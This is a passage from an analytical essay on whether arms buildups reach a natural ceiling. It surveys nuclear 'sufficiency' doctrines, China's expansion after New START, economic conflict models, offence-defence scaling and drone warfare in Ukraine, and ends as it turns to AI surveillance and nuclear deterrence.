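The no-spillover premise fails if money and factories released from one buildup feed another. In the 1950s, American policy deliberately moved resources the other way, from conventional forces to nuclear ones. President Eisenhower's "New Look" strategy relied on nuclear weapons to avoid paying for an army to match the Soviet one. Friedman and colleagues calculate that between 1954 and 1960 the Air Force's share of the military budget rose from 33 to 45 percent, while the combined share of the Army and Navy fell from 65 to 51 percent. In January 1960, Khrushchev similarly announced a cut of 1.2 million Soviet troops, arguing that missiles had made them less necessary. He suspended the cut the next year, during the Berlin crisis.

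The Army argued that once both sides could destroy each other, nobody would believe a threat to answer a small attack with all-out nuclear war, so the United States needed more conventional forces in Europe. Nuclear saturation can therefore encourage a conventional buildup, because the less a government can do with additional nuclear weapons, the stronger the case for tanks and troops. McNamara accepted part of the argument. One of his reasons in 1961 for not seeking a full first-strike capability was that it would use up resources needed for forces in Europe and other theatres.

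The budgets of the next few years do not show such a transfer. Smith's figures for Army and Marine general-purpose forces fall from $7.67 billion in fiscal 1962 to a planned $6.90 billion in 1965, and spending on the defence of North America also falls. Total American defence spending then rose from about $50 billion in 1965 to about $82 billion in 1968, but the increase largely paid for the war in Vietnam rather than a peacetime arms race. There was little to transfer anyway, since strategic offensive forces took less than a fifth of the defence budget even in 1962.

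The clearer spillover was within the nuclear programme. Limiting launchers did little to limit the organisations that made them. After finishing the first generation of launchers, laboratories and missile companies went on to develop multiple warheads and better guidance.

China is a more recent example. In *The Bomb is Back*, Zhao (2026) reviews Fiona Cunningham's book *Under the Nuclear Shadow*. Cunningham argues, in Zhao's summary, that Chinese strategists found nuclear weapons too blunt for controlling a conventional war and turned to other means of pressure, such as conventional missiles and anti-satellite weapons. While China's nuclear force stayed small, its conventional missile force became the world's largest.

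### Governments that declared sufficiency

American and Soviet leaders adopted "sufficiency" as policy three times during the Cold War, with very different results. The Eisenhower administration announced a "sufficiency" of air power in 1956, when the United States had about 3,700 warheads. By 1960 it had about 18,600. Eisenhower worried about having more weapons than he could use, and he knew from secret reconnaissance flights that Soviet bomber and missile forces were smaller than the public feared. But he could not reveal the flights' findings, and under pressure from Congress over supposed gaps in bombers and then missiles, he agreed to increase spending slightly and speed up the missile programmes.

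In January 1969, Nixon adopted "sufficiency" in place of his campaign promise of superiority. His administration then defined it by four criteria: the United States should be able to retaliate after a surprise attack, the Soviets should have no reason to strike first in a crisis, they should be unable to do much more damage to the United States than they would suffer, and defences should protect the country against small or accidental attacks. The criterion about comparative damage is a relative goal of the kind Huntington described, since every improvement in Soviet forces could require an American one.

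David Packard, the deputy defence secretary, joked that sufficiency was a good word to use in a speech but otherwise meant nothing. The number of US launchers stayed where McNamara had left it, but the first Minuteman missiles with three warheads entered service in 1970, and Poseidon followed in 1971. The doctrine may have made it easier for Nixon to accept a 1972 agreement that left the Soviets with more missiles, but the number of US strategic warheads roughly doubled during the 1970s.

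Much larger changes accompanied Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of "reasonable sufficiency". Soviet generals argued at first that sufficiency depended on what the United States and NATO did, which would have turned the policy back into parity, but Gorbachev overrode them. In December 1988 he announced that the Soviet Union would cut 500,000 troops and 10,000 tanks without waiting for an agreement, and it began to do so. By 1990 its nuclear stockpile was about 7,000 warheads below the 1986 peak.

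The Soviet Union under Gorbachev is the best case of a government that declared sufficiency, cut its forces and did not start another race. It isn't good evidence for saturation, though, because the cuts included tanks as well as warheads, and there is no ceiling on the usefulness of tanks that the Soviet army could have discovered in 1988. The Soviet economy was in serious trouble and Gorbachev wanted to end the Cold War, which gave him reasons to cut both.

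### States that stayed small

Every nuclear power other than the United States and Russia has managed with far fewer weapons. Britain's stockpile peaked at about 500 warheads and France's at a little over 500. Both are now below 300. India has about 190, Pakistan 170 and Israel 90.

Britain based its number of warheads mostly on one demanding target, Moscow. From the 1960s its planners wanted to be able to destroy the city without American help, using one submarine on patrol. When the Soviets put interceptors around Moscow, Britain spent about £1 billion on a system called Chevaline, which reduced the number of warheads by replacing one of the three on each missile with decoys and other equipment to confuse the defence. In 2010 the government planned to cut the stockpile to no more than 180 warheads by the mid-2020s, but Kristensen and colleagues think the cut never happened. In 2021 the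 government raised the limit to 260 instead, and the defence secretary cited Russian missile defences.

French strategists reasoned that a weaker France could deter a stronger country by threatening more damage than conquering France would be worth. France called this "strict sufficiency", and from 2008 it kept its arsenal below 300 warheads. India's official doctrine is "credible minimum deterrence" with a promise not to use nuclear weapons first. India has never said how many warheads this requires, and it treats the minimum as changing with circumstances.

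Lack of money explains only part of this restraint. In 1980 the American economy was about five times the size of Britain's, while the American arsenal was almost fifty times as large. Britain could have afforded many more warheads if it had thought them worth having. Pakistan and North Korea are much poorer than Britain, and both have kept building, though they started with small arsenals.

American protection explains the small nuclear arsenals of Britain and France better than it explains those of India and China, which had no American guarantee. Britain and France could leave the targeting of Soviet missile silos to the United States. The United States had to persuade about a dozen allies that it would fight for them, which gave it a reason to buy more weapons than its own protection required.

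Recent French policy fits this explanation. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron said that France would enlarge its arsenal and stop publishing its size, as VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* reports. He also offered to extend French protection to other European countries, according to The Wire China's *Why China's Nuclear Ambitions Are Worrying the World*. The larger force follows from a larger task and doubts about the American guarantee, not from Russia's cities becoming harder to destroy.

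Britain, France, India, Pakistan and Israel differ greatly in wealth, alliances and enemies, but all have kept between about 90 and 300 warheads in recent years. All five mainly want to deter by threatening retaliation. This is the best evidence that saturation makes a small force acceptable to a government with limited aims. It does not show whether any of them would keep a small force if it had the means and ambition to match a superpower.

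### China's expansion

For many years, sufficiency seemed to limit China's nuclear buildup. China became the world's second-largest economy in 2010, yet in 2020 the Pentagon still put its nuclear warhead stockpile in the "low 200s". *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026), from the Center for Global Security Research at the Livermore weapons laboratory, notes that Mao's successors appeared to follow his precedent of a restrained force until Xi Jinping took power in 2012.

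Tong Zhao, a Chinese nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, disputes that this restraint came from a belief in sufficiency. In *The Bomb is Back* he argues that Mao accepted a small force because China could not match the superpowers, an attempt Mao compared to a beggar competing with a king over treasures. Deng Xiaoping, who led China from the late 1970s, put economic growth first. His government did not deploy the neutron bomb that Chinese scientists had developed, and did not fund enough work to ensure that the country's only intercontinental missile could reliably reach the United States. The armed forces had wanted a larger and more capable arsenal since the 1980s.

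Poverty can't be the whole explanation, because the restraint outlasted it by at least a decade. Deng's choices also show that Chinese leaders could tolerate a force whose survival was in doubt, a weaker standard than McNamara's. But if Zhao is right about the armed forces, the political leadership held the number down, and a new leader could let it rise.

China's stockpile has since roughly tripled. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that China has about 620 warheads, nearly all of which they classify as stored separately from the missiles. To reach a total above 600, they had to assume that up to 160 of the warheads are for three new missile silo fields, so their estimate depends partly on the Pentagon's. The Pentagon says the stockpile grew more slowly in 2024 but still expects it to pass 1,000 by 2030. Its reports since 2023 have left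 out an earlier projection of 1,500 by 2035.

American projections of Chinese forces have a poor record. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought that China might have more than 800 warheads by 1994. In 1999 it projected more than 460 by 2020, at least twice the number the Pentagon reported in 2020. The evidence for the present expansion is firmer, since commercial satellites have photographed the silo fields and the Pentagon believes that China has put more than 100 missiles in them. The supply of fissile material may also limit the expansion. Kristensen and colleagues judge that China has enough plutonium and highly enriched uranium for about 1,000 warheads but would have to produce more to go far beyond that.

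Beijing says its policy has not changed. *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (Liang, 2026) reports that a government white paper of November 2025 promised to keep nuclear forces "at the minimum level required for national security". The promise could be true if the minimum has risen. With accurate missiles and better satellites, the United States could destroy more of a small force before launch, and missile defences could stop some of what remained.

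The earlier formula shows roughly how much this could matter. Threatening a quarter of the American population takes 124 delivered warheads on the 2001 count, so if four in five work, 155 have to survive an American first strike. That is 78 percent of an arsenal of 200, 25 percent of 620 and 16 percent of 1,000. A Chinese planner cautious enough to expect only 16 percent to survive could want 1,000 warheads for retaliation alone. These percentages treat every warhead as able to reach the American mainland, and some can't, so the real margin for losses is smaller. But China lived for decades with a much less certain ability to retaliate, so the planner's caution would need explaining.

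Zhao doubts that survival is the main motive. In an earlier study, *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (2024), he notes that American capabilities have improved gradually, and that China did not greatly enlarge its forces after Reagan launched his missile defence programme in 1983 or after the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Fixed silos are also a costly way to beat missile defences compared with decoys or manoeuvring missiles. Shortly before the silos were discovered, senior Chinese experts were arguing that the existing deterrent was largely credible. If American weapons were the cause, Beijing could have said so, but state media first claimed that the silos were windmills.

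Zhao argues that Xi believes a stronger arsenal will make the United States accept China's rise and treat it with more respect. Chinese leaders have always linked nuclear weapons to status, but Xi also removed earlier limits on the armed forces' nuclear programmes and left the traditional policy experts out of the decision. Scholars of nuclear crises have not settled whether larger arsenals bring political advantage, and a government that believes they do has no obvious point at which to stop building.

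Some American military leaders say China wants to match or surpass the United States. Kristensen and colleagues find no evidence for this, since even 1,500 warheads would be less than half the American stockpile. The two other explanations are compatible. Fear for the force's survival could explain why China built silos and is developing an early-warning system, while Xi's political aims could explain why it did so much at once. Golden Dome came too late to have caused the expansion but could prolong it. The timing makes Zhao's account of the programme's scale more convincing, but that account relies on inference about a small circle of leaders who have explained very little.

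If Beijing is protecting its ability to retaliate, the sufficiency argument's sizing premise holds but its independence premise fails, and China's arsenal should level off once it is safe. If Zhao is right, both premises fail.

### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals, weakened for years before it lapsed in February 2026. Besides capping warheads, it limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and in 2023 the two governments stopped exchanging the data that outsiders had used to check their numbers.

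Lewis and Stein (2026), in the arms control podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported informal understanding that neither the United States nor Russia would do anything drastic for six months. Russia said it would keep to the treaty's limits as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*. President Trump wants a treaty that includes China, but Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) reports that Beijing is reluctant because its arsenal is much smaller. Blinova (2026), writing for Russian state media in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, reports that the three countries' leaders repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won when they met in Shenzhen in November. Neither that statement nor the dialogue they promised limits any country's warheads.

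Kristensen and Korda give these figures for January 2026, just before the treaty lapsed.

| Country | Warheads in military stockpile | Recent direction |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | Slightly higher estimate, partly from new information |
| United States | 3,700 | Roughly stable |
| China | 620 | Growing |
| France | 290 | Stable, increase planned |
| Britain | 225 | Stable, higher limit since 2021 |
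| India | 190 | Growing slowly |
| Pakistan | 170 | Stable, likely to grow |
| Israel | 90 | Stable |
| North Korea | 60 | Likely to grow |

The total of 9,745 is about 130 more than a year earlier. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026), the number of usable warheads rose in 2025 for the ninth year in a row. The increases are small compared with those of the 1960s. China accounts for about 20 of the added warheads, and most of the rest comes from a higher estimate for Russia. The Pentagon predicted a large rise in Russia's short-range nuclear weapons, but Kristensen and Korda have so far found no sign of it (*Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*).

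The United States and Russia are still paying to keep forces of about the size they already have. The United States is replacing its land-based missiles, submarines and bombers at the same time. Its new land-based missile, Sentinel, is at least four years late and about 81 percent over its original cost. Kristensen and Korda write that the government dismissed apparently viable and much cheaper alternatives before approving it. Russia's new heavy missile, Sarmat, is more than eight years behind schedule.

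Without the treaty, the United States could increase its deployed forces quickly. It has about 1,900 warheads in storage, and most of its 400 Minuteman missiles carry one warhead but were designed for three. Refilling them would add up to 800 warheads without new missiles. Those warheads would add little to a threat against Russian cities, for which 51 delivered warheads are enough by the 2001 count. They would be useful for attacking Chinese and Russian silos, or to a president who wanted more warheads than both rivals.

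## Contests decided by relative strength, and fronts that fill up

A president who wants more warheads than both rivals is judging nuclear weapons the way governments have usually judged armies and fleets, by comparison with the enemy's. If all other military power depends on that comparison, only nuclear weapons reach saturation, and the sufficiency argument applies to little else. In the standard economic model of conflict, rivals never reach a point where they have enough. Some models of ground fronts and software security do include such a point, and the war in Ukraine provides a rough test of them.

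### The ratio contest

Economists model conflict with a contest success function, a formula that gives each side's expected success from what both sides invest. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, compare it to the formulas that turn labour and machinery into goods, except that here the two sides' inputs work against each other. The most common version is the ratio form:

*p* = *A*^*m* / (*A*^*m* + *B*^*m*)

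*A* and *B* are the two sides' arms, and *p* is the first side's chance of winning, or its share of whatever is at stake. The exponent *m* is the decisiveness of the contest, meaning how strongly a lead in arms affects *p*. A side with twice its rival's arms wins 54 percent of the time if *m* is 0.25, 67 percent if it is 1, and 80 percent if it is 2.

Only the ratio of the two forces matters in these contests. An army with 200 tanks against 100 has the same chance of winning as one with 2,000 against 1,000, so no number of tanks is enough in itself. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show how to give the defender an advantage by weighting its arms more heavily. That might raise its chance against an equal force from 50 percent to 75, but a given ratio still produces the same odds whatever the size of the forces.

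Marginal returns do fall in this contest. If *m* is 1 and both sides have 100 tanks, one more tank raises its owner's chance of winning by about a quarter of a percentage point. With 1,000 tanks on each side, it adds about a fortieth of a percentage point. Whether that is a reason to stop building tanks depends on the value of the prize, which usually grows along with the economies that pay for them.

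### A constant share of output

The UCLA economist Jack Hirshleifer published a model in 1988 in which two rivals divide their resources between producing goods and fighting over them. Garfinkel and Skaperdas credit him with the modern form of the idea, though the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo had published a similar model in 1954 that other economists ignored.

Suppose two equal rivals each have resources *R*. Each spends some on arms and uses the rest to produce goods. All the goods go into a common pool, and the ratio contest determines how the rivals split it. The first side therefore receives

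*p* × (2*R* − *A* − *B*)

When both sides have the same arms, one more unit raises the first side's share by *m*/(4*A*). The pool is worth 2(*R* − *A*), so the extra unit gains it *m*(*R* − *A*)/(2*A*). The unit also takes away resources that would have produced one more unit of goods, half of which the first side would have received, so it costs 1/2. Each side keeps arming until the gain equals the cost:

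*m*(*R* − *A*)/(2*A*) = 1/2, so *A*/*R* = *m*/(1 + *m*)

The share of all resources spent on arms is 20 percent if *m* is 0.25, half if *m* is 1, and two-thirds if *m* is 2. Neither side gains from this spending, since each still receives half the pool. If they could trust each other to disarm, both would have more.

*The Paradox of Power* (Hirshleifer 1991) presents a version of the model in which the two economies can depend on each other, as trading partners do. Heley (2022) rebuilds that version in code and writes out its equations. For equal rivals, these equations again give arms equal to *m* times productive effort, so the share of effort going to arms is still *m*/(1 + *m*), however closely the economies are linked.

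The size of the economy does not appear in the formula for a ratio contest. With *m* at 0.25, arms would take 20 percent of a $1 trillion economy and 20 percent of a $10 trillion one, or $200 billion and $2 trillion a year. If a force able to destroy a rival's cities costs $50 billion a year, it would take 5 percent of the smaller economy and half a percent of the larger, so sufficiency becomes easier to afford as the economy grows.

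No government spends on that scale in peacetime. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put world military spending at about 2.5 percent of economic output in 2024, and the United States spent less than 10 percent even at the height of the Vietnam War. The model overstates spending because it assumes that everything both sides produce is at stake, while a state that wins a border province or a trade dispute takes far less. If only a tenth of each side's output is at stake, the same calculation with *m* at 1 gives 5 percent instead of 50. But the share of output spent on arms still stays constant as the economies grow, unless growth reduces the fraction of output a rival could take.

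A lead in wealth does not necessarily end the contest either. Suppose one rival has 150 units of resources, the other has 50, and *m* is 0.5. In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's version, both spend about 33 units on arms, or 22 percent of the richer side's resources and 67 percent of the poorer side's. Each then receives half of the remaining 133 units. The poorer side ends up with 67, more than it could have produced on its own, so it has good reason to keep arming. Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power and found that the richer side improves its relative position only when decisiveness is high enough.

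In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), Hirshleifer concluded that rivals can carry on like this only if decisiveness is low and both have incomes above the minimum they need to survive. Otherwise the balance collapses, and the buildup ends because one side has lost rather than because of saturation. This is one of the endings Huntington described.

### Whether both sides can disarm

In the ratio form, two unarmed rivals can never stay unarmed, because they would split the prize equally, while either could take all of it by acquiring a single rifle. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, called this a crucial flaw, since peace and surrender both happen.

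He proposed a difference form, in which the odds depend on the gap between the two sides' forces:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(*k*(*B* − *A*)))

Here *k* sets how much each unit of the gap matters. If *k* is 0.04, a lead of 50 units gives an 88 percent chance of winning, whether the forces are 60 and 10 or 1,060 and 1,010. A side with no arms still gets something, because the winner has to find and carry off the spoils. The first unit of arms therefore brings only a modest gain, and if the prize is worth 100 units or less, neither side finds that first unit worth buying.

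One side can also do best by not arming at all. In Hirshleifer's example, one rival values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The first spends about 66 units on arms, and the second spends nothing and accepts a 7 percent share. That is much closer to a buildup that stops at a finite size, but it stops because the weaker side values the prize less, and it would resume if the prize became more valuable to both.

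Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited battles on open ground with good information, and the difference form suited wars in which the loser has places to hide and the winner gets tired. The two forms lead to opposite conclusions about whether disarmament can last, so the choice between them should rest on how real battles go.

### Lanchester's law and the search for *m*

In the First World War period the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out what happens when every soldier on each side can aim at any enemy soldier. Each side then loses troops at a rate that depends on the number of enemies still shooting. If *a* and *b* are the rates at which one soldier on each side kills enemies, the quantity

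*a* × *A*² − *b* × *B*²

stays the same from the start of the battle to the end. This is Lanchester's square law. If 1,000 soldiers fight 800 of equal skill until one side has nobody left, the larger force wins with 600 survivors, the square root of 1,000² − 800².

Doubling an army's size more than doubles its fighting strength, because each extra soldier both shoots at the enemy and spreads the enemy's fire. An army outnumbered two to one needs soldiers four times as effective to match its enemy. Concentrating forces also helps. If 1,000 soldiers fight an equally large enemy that arrives in two groups of 500, one after the other, they destroy both groups and have about 707 left.

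When soldiers fire blindly into an area or fight one against one, the advantage disappears. Losses then follow a linear law, so if 1,000 soldiers fight 800 equally effective ones until one side is wiped out, 200 survive.

Lanchester's battles involve no luck, so the stronger force always wins. Hirshleifer pointed out that this is the ratio form with an infinite *m*. The spending formula then implies that both rivals would spend everything they have on arms, which is a good reason to doubt that Lanchester's model of battle describes a whole rivalry.

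In 2007 Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of any contest success function. Hwang (2009) then estimated several in *Contest Success Functions*, using data from battles in seventeenth-century Europe and the Second World War. He also proposed a general formula that includes the ratio and difference forms as special cases, so that the data could help choose between them.

Hao Jia and Skaperdas (2011) listed reasons why such estimates are hard to trust. One is that commanders choose their battles, and if they attack only when they expect to win, modest leads will look decisive in the data. Another is that the relationship can change abruptly with technology, so an estimate from the age of the musket may not apply to tanks.

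The shape of the curve is also in dispute. Ewerhart notes that accounts of military practice describe rising returns to extra troops until a force matches its enemy, and falling returns afterwards. In the ratio form, returns begin to fall too early to match these accounts. With *m* at 2, they fall once a force is 58 percent as large as its enemy's. The military historian Trevor Dupuy's curves for fighting between Allied and German forces put the turning point close to equal strength, with a slight shift that he attributed to German units being more effective.

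Tests of Lanchester's laws have given mixed results. A 1954 study found that the square law fitted the American capture of Iwo Jima well. Fifty years later, Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes compared several versions with daily data from the battles of Kursk and the Ardennes and found that none of the basic laws fitted particularly well.

This work has not produced a reliable estimate of *m*. Even a good estimate from battles would not apply in peacetime, when governments compete over influence, bargaining power and the risk of war. The formula therefore cannot predict what a rivalry will cost, but it shows that buildups have no natural end if only relative strength counts and the stakes grow with the rivals' economies.

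### A front that fills up

The British military writer Basil Liddell Hart argued in 1960 that a defender needs a certain ratio of troops to space to hold a front without gaps. Below that ratio, an attacker can concentrate on a weak point and break through. The political scientist John Mearsheimer applied this idea to NATO in the 1980s, estimating that one brigade could hold 7 to 15 kilometres. On that basis, a 750-kilometre front across West Germany needed 50 to 107 brigades, plus reserves.

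The length of the front determines how many brigades are needed, just as the number of cities determined how many warheads assured destruction required. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) use a simple model of this kind to study how an attacker's chances change when both sides' forces grow in step. In their model, growth helps the attacker first and the defender later, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

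The attacker can strike at any of ten points on a front, and the defender, not knowing which, spreads its forces evenly. At most one unit of force can usefully fight at each point, because a larger force would be crowded and an easy target for artillery. The attacker therefore puts one full unit at as many points as it can. Attackers break through only where they outnumber defenders by more than two to one, and the number that gets through is the number of attackers there minus twice the number of defenders. With equal forces, the results are as follows.

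| Units on each side | Defenders at each point | Points attacked | Units that break through | Share of the attack that breaks through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 1.2 | 60% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0 | 0% |

The two sides' forces are equal in every row, so a ratio contest would give the same odds throughout. Here the attacker does best with two or three units and makes no progress with five.

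Beyond that point the attacker cannot recover by growing. With ten units it could attack all ten points at full strength, and half a unit of defenders at each would still stop it. The defender needs

points × largest useful attacking force at one point / breakthrough ratio = 10 × 1 / 2 = 5 units

whatever the size of the rival's army. This is the independence premise, in a type of warfare that has nothing to do with cities or nuclear weapons.

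Garfinkel and Dafoe's model is very simple, with identical points, an attacker whose target the defender cannot guess, and no reinforcements. They report that more realistic assumptions about reinforcements and losses do not seem to change the basic mechanism. An earlier model by Stephen Biddle and colleagues (1991), with several dozen parameters, gave the same pattern, in which larger forces helped the attacker at low force levels and hurt it at high ones.

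Their historical examples are consistent with this, but neither is strong evidence. France built the Maginot Line along part of its eastern border but did not extend it along the Belgian frontier, partly because of the cost, and in 1940 Germany attacked through Belgium. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defence would have done better if both sides had had twice the resources. But French commanders also misjudged where the main attack would come and sent their best troops to the wrong place, and more money might not have prevented that.

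In Normandy in 1944, the Allies used deception to make Germany spread its troops across many possible landing sites. Even so, the Allies suffered several times as many casualties as the Germans on the beaches, and Sword Beach became congested, which suggests that they were landing nearly as many troops as they could usefully concentrate there. If both sides had had far more troops, Germany might have been able to hold every likely site.

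### Ten software flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in the search for software flaws. A zero-day is a flaw that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. Suppose a program contains ten flaws, each unit of effort finds one at random, and the defender fixes whatever it finds. An attacker who finds *A* flaws when the defender has found *D* can expect *A* × (10 − *D*)/10 zero-days.

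The last column shows the chance that the attacker ends up with at least one flaw, if both sides find exactly as many as their effort allows.

| Effort on each side | Flaws the defender misses | Expected zero-days | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.6 | 98% |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | over 99% |
| 9 | 1 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The expected number of zero-days rises and then falls, as in the invasion model. But an attacker often needs only one flaw, so the defender gains almost no security until it has found nearly all of them. A defender that has found nine flaws out of ten is still much less secure than one that has found all ten, whereas four units on the ground front already stop most of the attack.

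The model also leaves out new flaws. Developers keep changing their software, so a defender who reached ten would have to go on searching just to stay there. But two sides using similar tools may find the same flaws, which helps the defender because it can fix what the attacker would have used. Garfinkel and Dafoe concluded that better automated tools could favour either side in the short run, but would favour the defender in the long run if the tools found most flaws faster than developers introduced new ones.

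### Where defences do not fill up

Garfinkel and Dafoe identify four conditions that together produce offensive-then-defensive scaling. In these conditions, a "point" is a place on a front or an individual flaw in a program.

- A defender who covers a point as fully as possible can stop almost any attack there.
- With enough investment, the defender can cover every point that fully.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to find at least one point where its coverage greatly exceeds the defender's.
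- The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, and achieves something if it succeeds at one.

They doubt that missile defence meets the second condition. In their example, a warship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of stopping its target. An attack by ten missiles lands two hits on average, and an attack by 1,000 lands 200. Equal growth in missiles and interceptors therefore helps the attacker at every size. To hold the damage to two hits against 1,000 missiles, the ship would need almost four interceptors per missile.

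The defence would saturate only if the ship could fill the sky with interceptors so densely that no path to it remained open. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought this unlikely, since the interceptors would get in each other's way and destroy one another. A ship also has limited room to store them. Defence against long-range nuclear missiles faces a similar problem.

Garfinkel and Dafoe were less sure about swarms of small drones. Defending drones could hover around a target, coordinate with each other and attack several enemies in turn, so they might block every path of attack in a way that interceptors can't. They called it plausible but far from certain that the defender would eventually benefit, and nobody had fought such a war when they wrote in 2019.

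### The front in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has since challenged both ideas. In September 2022 Ukraine attacked a thinly held part of the front in the Kharkiv region and, according to President Zelensky, retook more than 6,000 square kilometres in under two weeks. In all of 2025, Russia captured about 4,800 square kilometres, or 0.8 percent of Ukraine. Seth Jones and Riley McCabe of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calculated in January 2026 that Russia's main offensives since 2024 had advanced between 15 and 70 metres a day.

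The front was about 1,200 kilometres long, and in many places Ukraine defended it with groups of two or three soldiers hundreds of metres apart. Drones are the main reason this line mostly held, though it looked weak enough to break easily. Each side could see and hit almost anything that moved within ten kilometres or more of the line, so a large armoured column was likely to lose its vehicles before it arrived.

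In terms of the invasion model, drones reduced the force that an attacker could usefully concentrate at one point. If that limit falls from one unit to 0.4, the defender needs two units instead of five to fill the front. A new weapon can therefore reduce the force needed to saturate a front of the same length.

Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, reported in February 2025 that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. Zelensky said in January 2026 that they accounted for over 80 percent of enemy targets, and that Ukrainian forces had recorded about 820,000 drone hits on video during 2025. His figures come from a government at war, and a hit does not always destroy the target.

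Drones are only part of the explanation. Biddle argued in 2023 that changes in technology could not explain why some offensives in Ukraine had succeeded and others had failed with similar weapons. He put more weight on whether the defenders had dug in deeply, laid minefields and kept reserves. On this view, the force needed to fill a front depends on how well an army uses its troops as well as on how many it has.

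The front also still had gaps. In August 2025 small groups of Russian soldiers slipped through the line near Dobropillia, in eastern Ukraine, and got roughly 15 kilometres behind it before Ukrainian reserves cut most of them off. A few soldiers on foot can get through where a tank column can't, but they can't exploit the gap unless more troops can follow.

Electronic warfare, the jamming of an enemy's radio signals, could in principle bring defence against drones to a point where more equipment adds little. An interceptor stops one drone, but a jammer that covers a stretch of front and the right frequencies affects every drone that relies on them, however many arrive. Watling and Reynolds estimated in 2023 that Russia had at least one major jamming system for every ten kilometres of front. At that density, about 120 systems would cover all 1,200 kilometres.

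Their later report found that between 60 and 80 percent of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets, though jamming was only one of the causes. Both armies responded to jamming by changing frequencies and, increasingly, by flying drones controlled through a thin optical fibre instead of a radio link, which makes jammers useless against them. A defence that has covered every point against one weapon may have to start again when the enemy introduces another.

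Attacks on cities followed the pattern Garfinkel and Dafoe expected of missiles. On the night of 6 September 2025, Russia launched 810 drones, including decoys. Ukraine's air force said it shot down or jammed 747 of them (92 percent), and more than 50 struck targets. At the same interception rate, an attack twice as large would score about twice as many hits.

### What a full front costs

Neither side in Ukraine could easily break through in 2025, yet neither could spend less. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, which covers a single round of fighting, an attack by one unit against half a unit of defenders fails, but both forces are wiped out. If the defender did not replace its half unit, a second wave would face no defenders. A front can therefore be full and still consume troops and weapons for as long as the attacker keeps attacking.

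Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025, which is more than 12,000 a day, or about ten a day for each kilometre of front. At roughly $500 each, they would cost a little over $2 billion, which is cheap for such important weapons. The loss of soldiers is a far heavier burden. Jones and McCabe estimated that Russia lost about 415,000 killed and wounded in 2025, or around 86 for each square kilometre it gained. Ukraine's 2026 budget allocated 27 percent of the country's expected output to defence, not counting most of the weapons its allies supply.

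These wartime costs matter to the peacetime sufficiency argument because governments prepare in peacetime for the war they expect. A government that expects a war like this one needs a fixed number of troops to fill the front, but the amount of ammunition it needs depends on how long the enemy can keep fighting. Two years at Ukraine's planned rate would take nine million drones. If a rival prepares for four years of war, the defender has a reason to do the same.

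Drones also become obsolete within months as jammers improve, so stockpiled drones make a poor reserve. A government may do better to maintain factories and engineers who can keep changing the design. The competition between drones and jammers has no obvious limit, even if there is a limit to how many soldiers a front can hold.

### Arms burdens between strong defence and strong attack

Filling a front should make attack difficult and so reduce what states spend to deter each other. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe examined this in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, using a model in which two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They varied the offence-defence balance, meaning the advantage that factors other than the amount of arms, such as technology, geography and tactics, give an attacker or a defender.

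When defence is very strong, a small army is enough to deter an attack, so both states keep the peace cheaply. As attacking becomes easier, each needs more arms to deter the other, until deterrence fails and they fight. Wartime spending is highest when neither attack nor defence has the advantage, because extra arms change the odds most in that case. If the attacker has an overwhelming advantage, striking first matters more than having another division, so states arm less and wars are shorter.

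Both states are therefore best off when defence is strong, worst off in the middle, where deterrence is expensive and wars are long, and somewhat better off again when attack is very strong. Bressler and colleagues illustrate the case of very strong attack with Japan, where more than a century of war between local lords ended around 1600 after new weapons and organisation let three successive leaders conquer and unify the country. They stress that they are not recommending conquest and that unifying by agreement is better.

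Their result makes the later benefit of a full front harder to reach. In the invasion model, two states that each grow from one unit to two become more vulnerable to each other, and both must reach five before neither can break through. If they run short of money at three, they are worse off than if they had stayed at one, and each will have good reason to buy more. They could in principle agree to go straight to five, but from the outside the buildup would look the same as preparation for an attack, since the model uses the same units for attack and defense.

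A government also has to recognise when a front is full. Bressler and colleagues note that leaders have often overestimated the prospects of attack. Austria-Hungary expected a quick victory over Serbia in 1914, as Germany did over the Soviet Union in 1941. Iraq expected the same when it invaded Iran in 1980, but the war lasted eight years and left the border almost unchanged.

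## Whether AI removes the ceiling between states

Drones made the front in Ukraine easier to hold because each side could see almost everything that moved near it. But better surveillance could weaken nuclear deterrence, which depends on submarines and truck-mounted missiles that the enemy can't find. If artificial intelligence (AI) let one state find its rival's, the rival would need more weapons to keep the same ability to retaliate.

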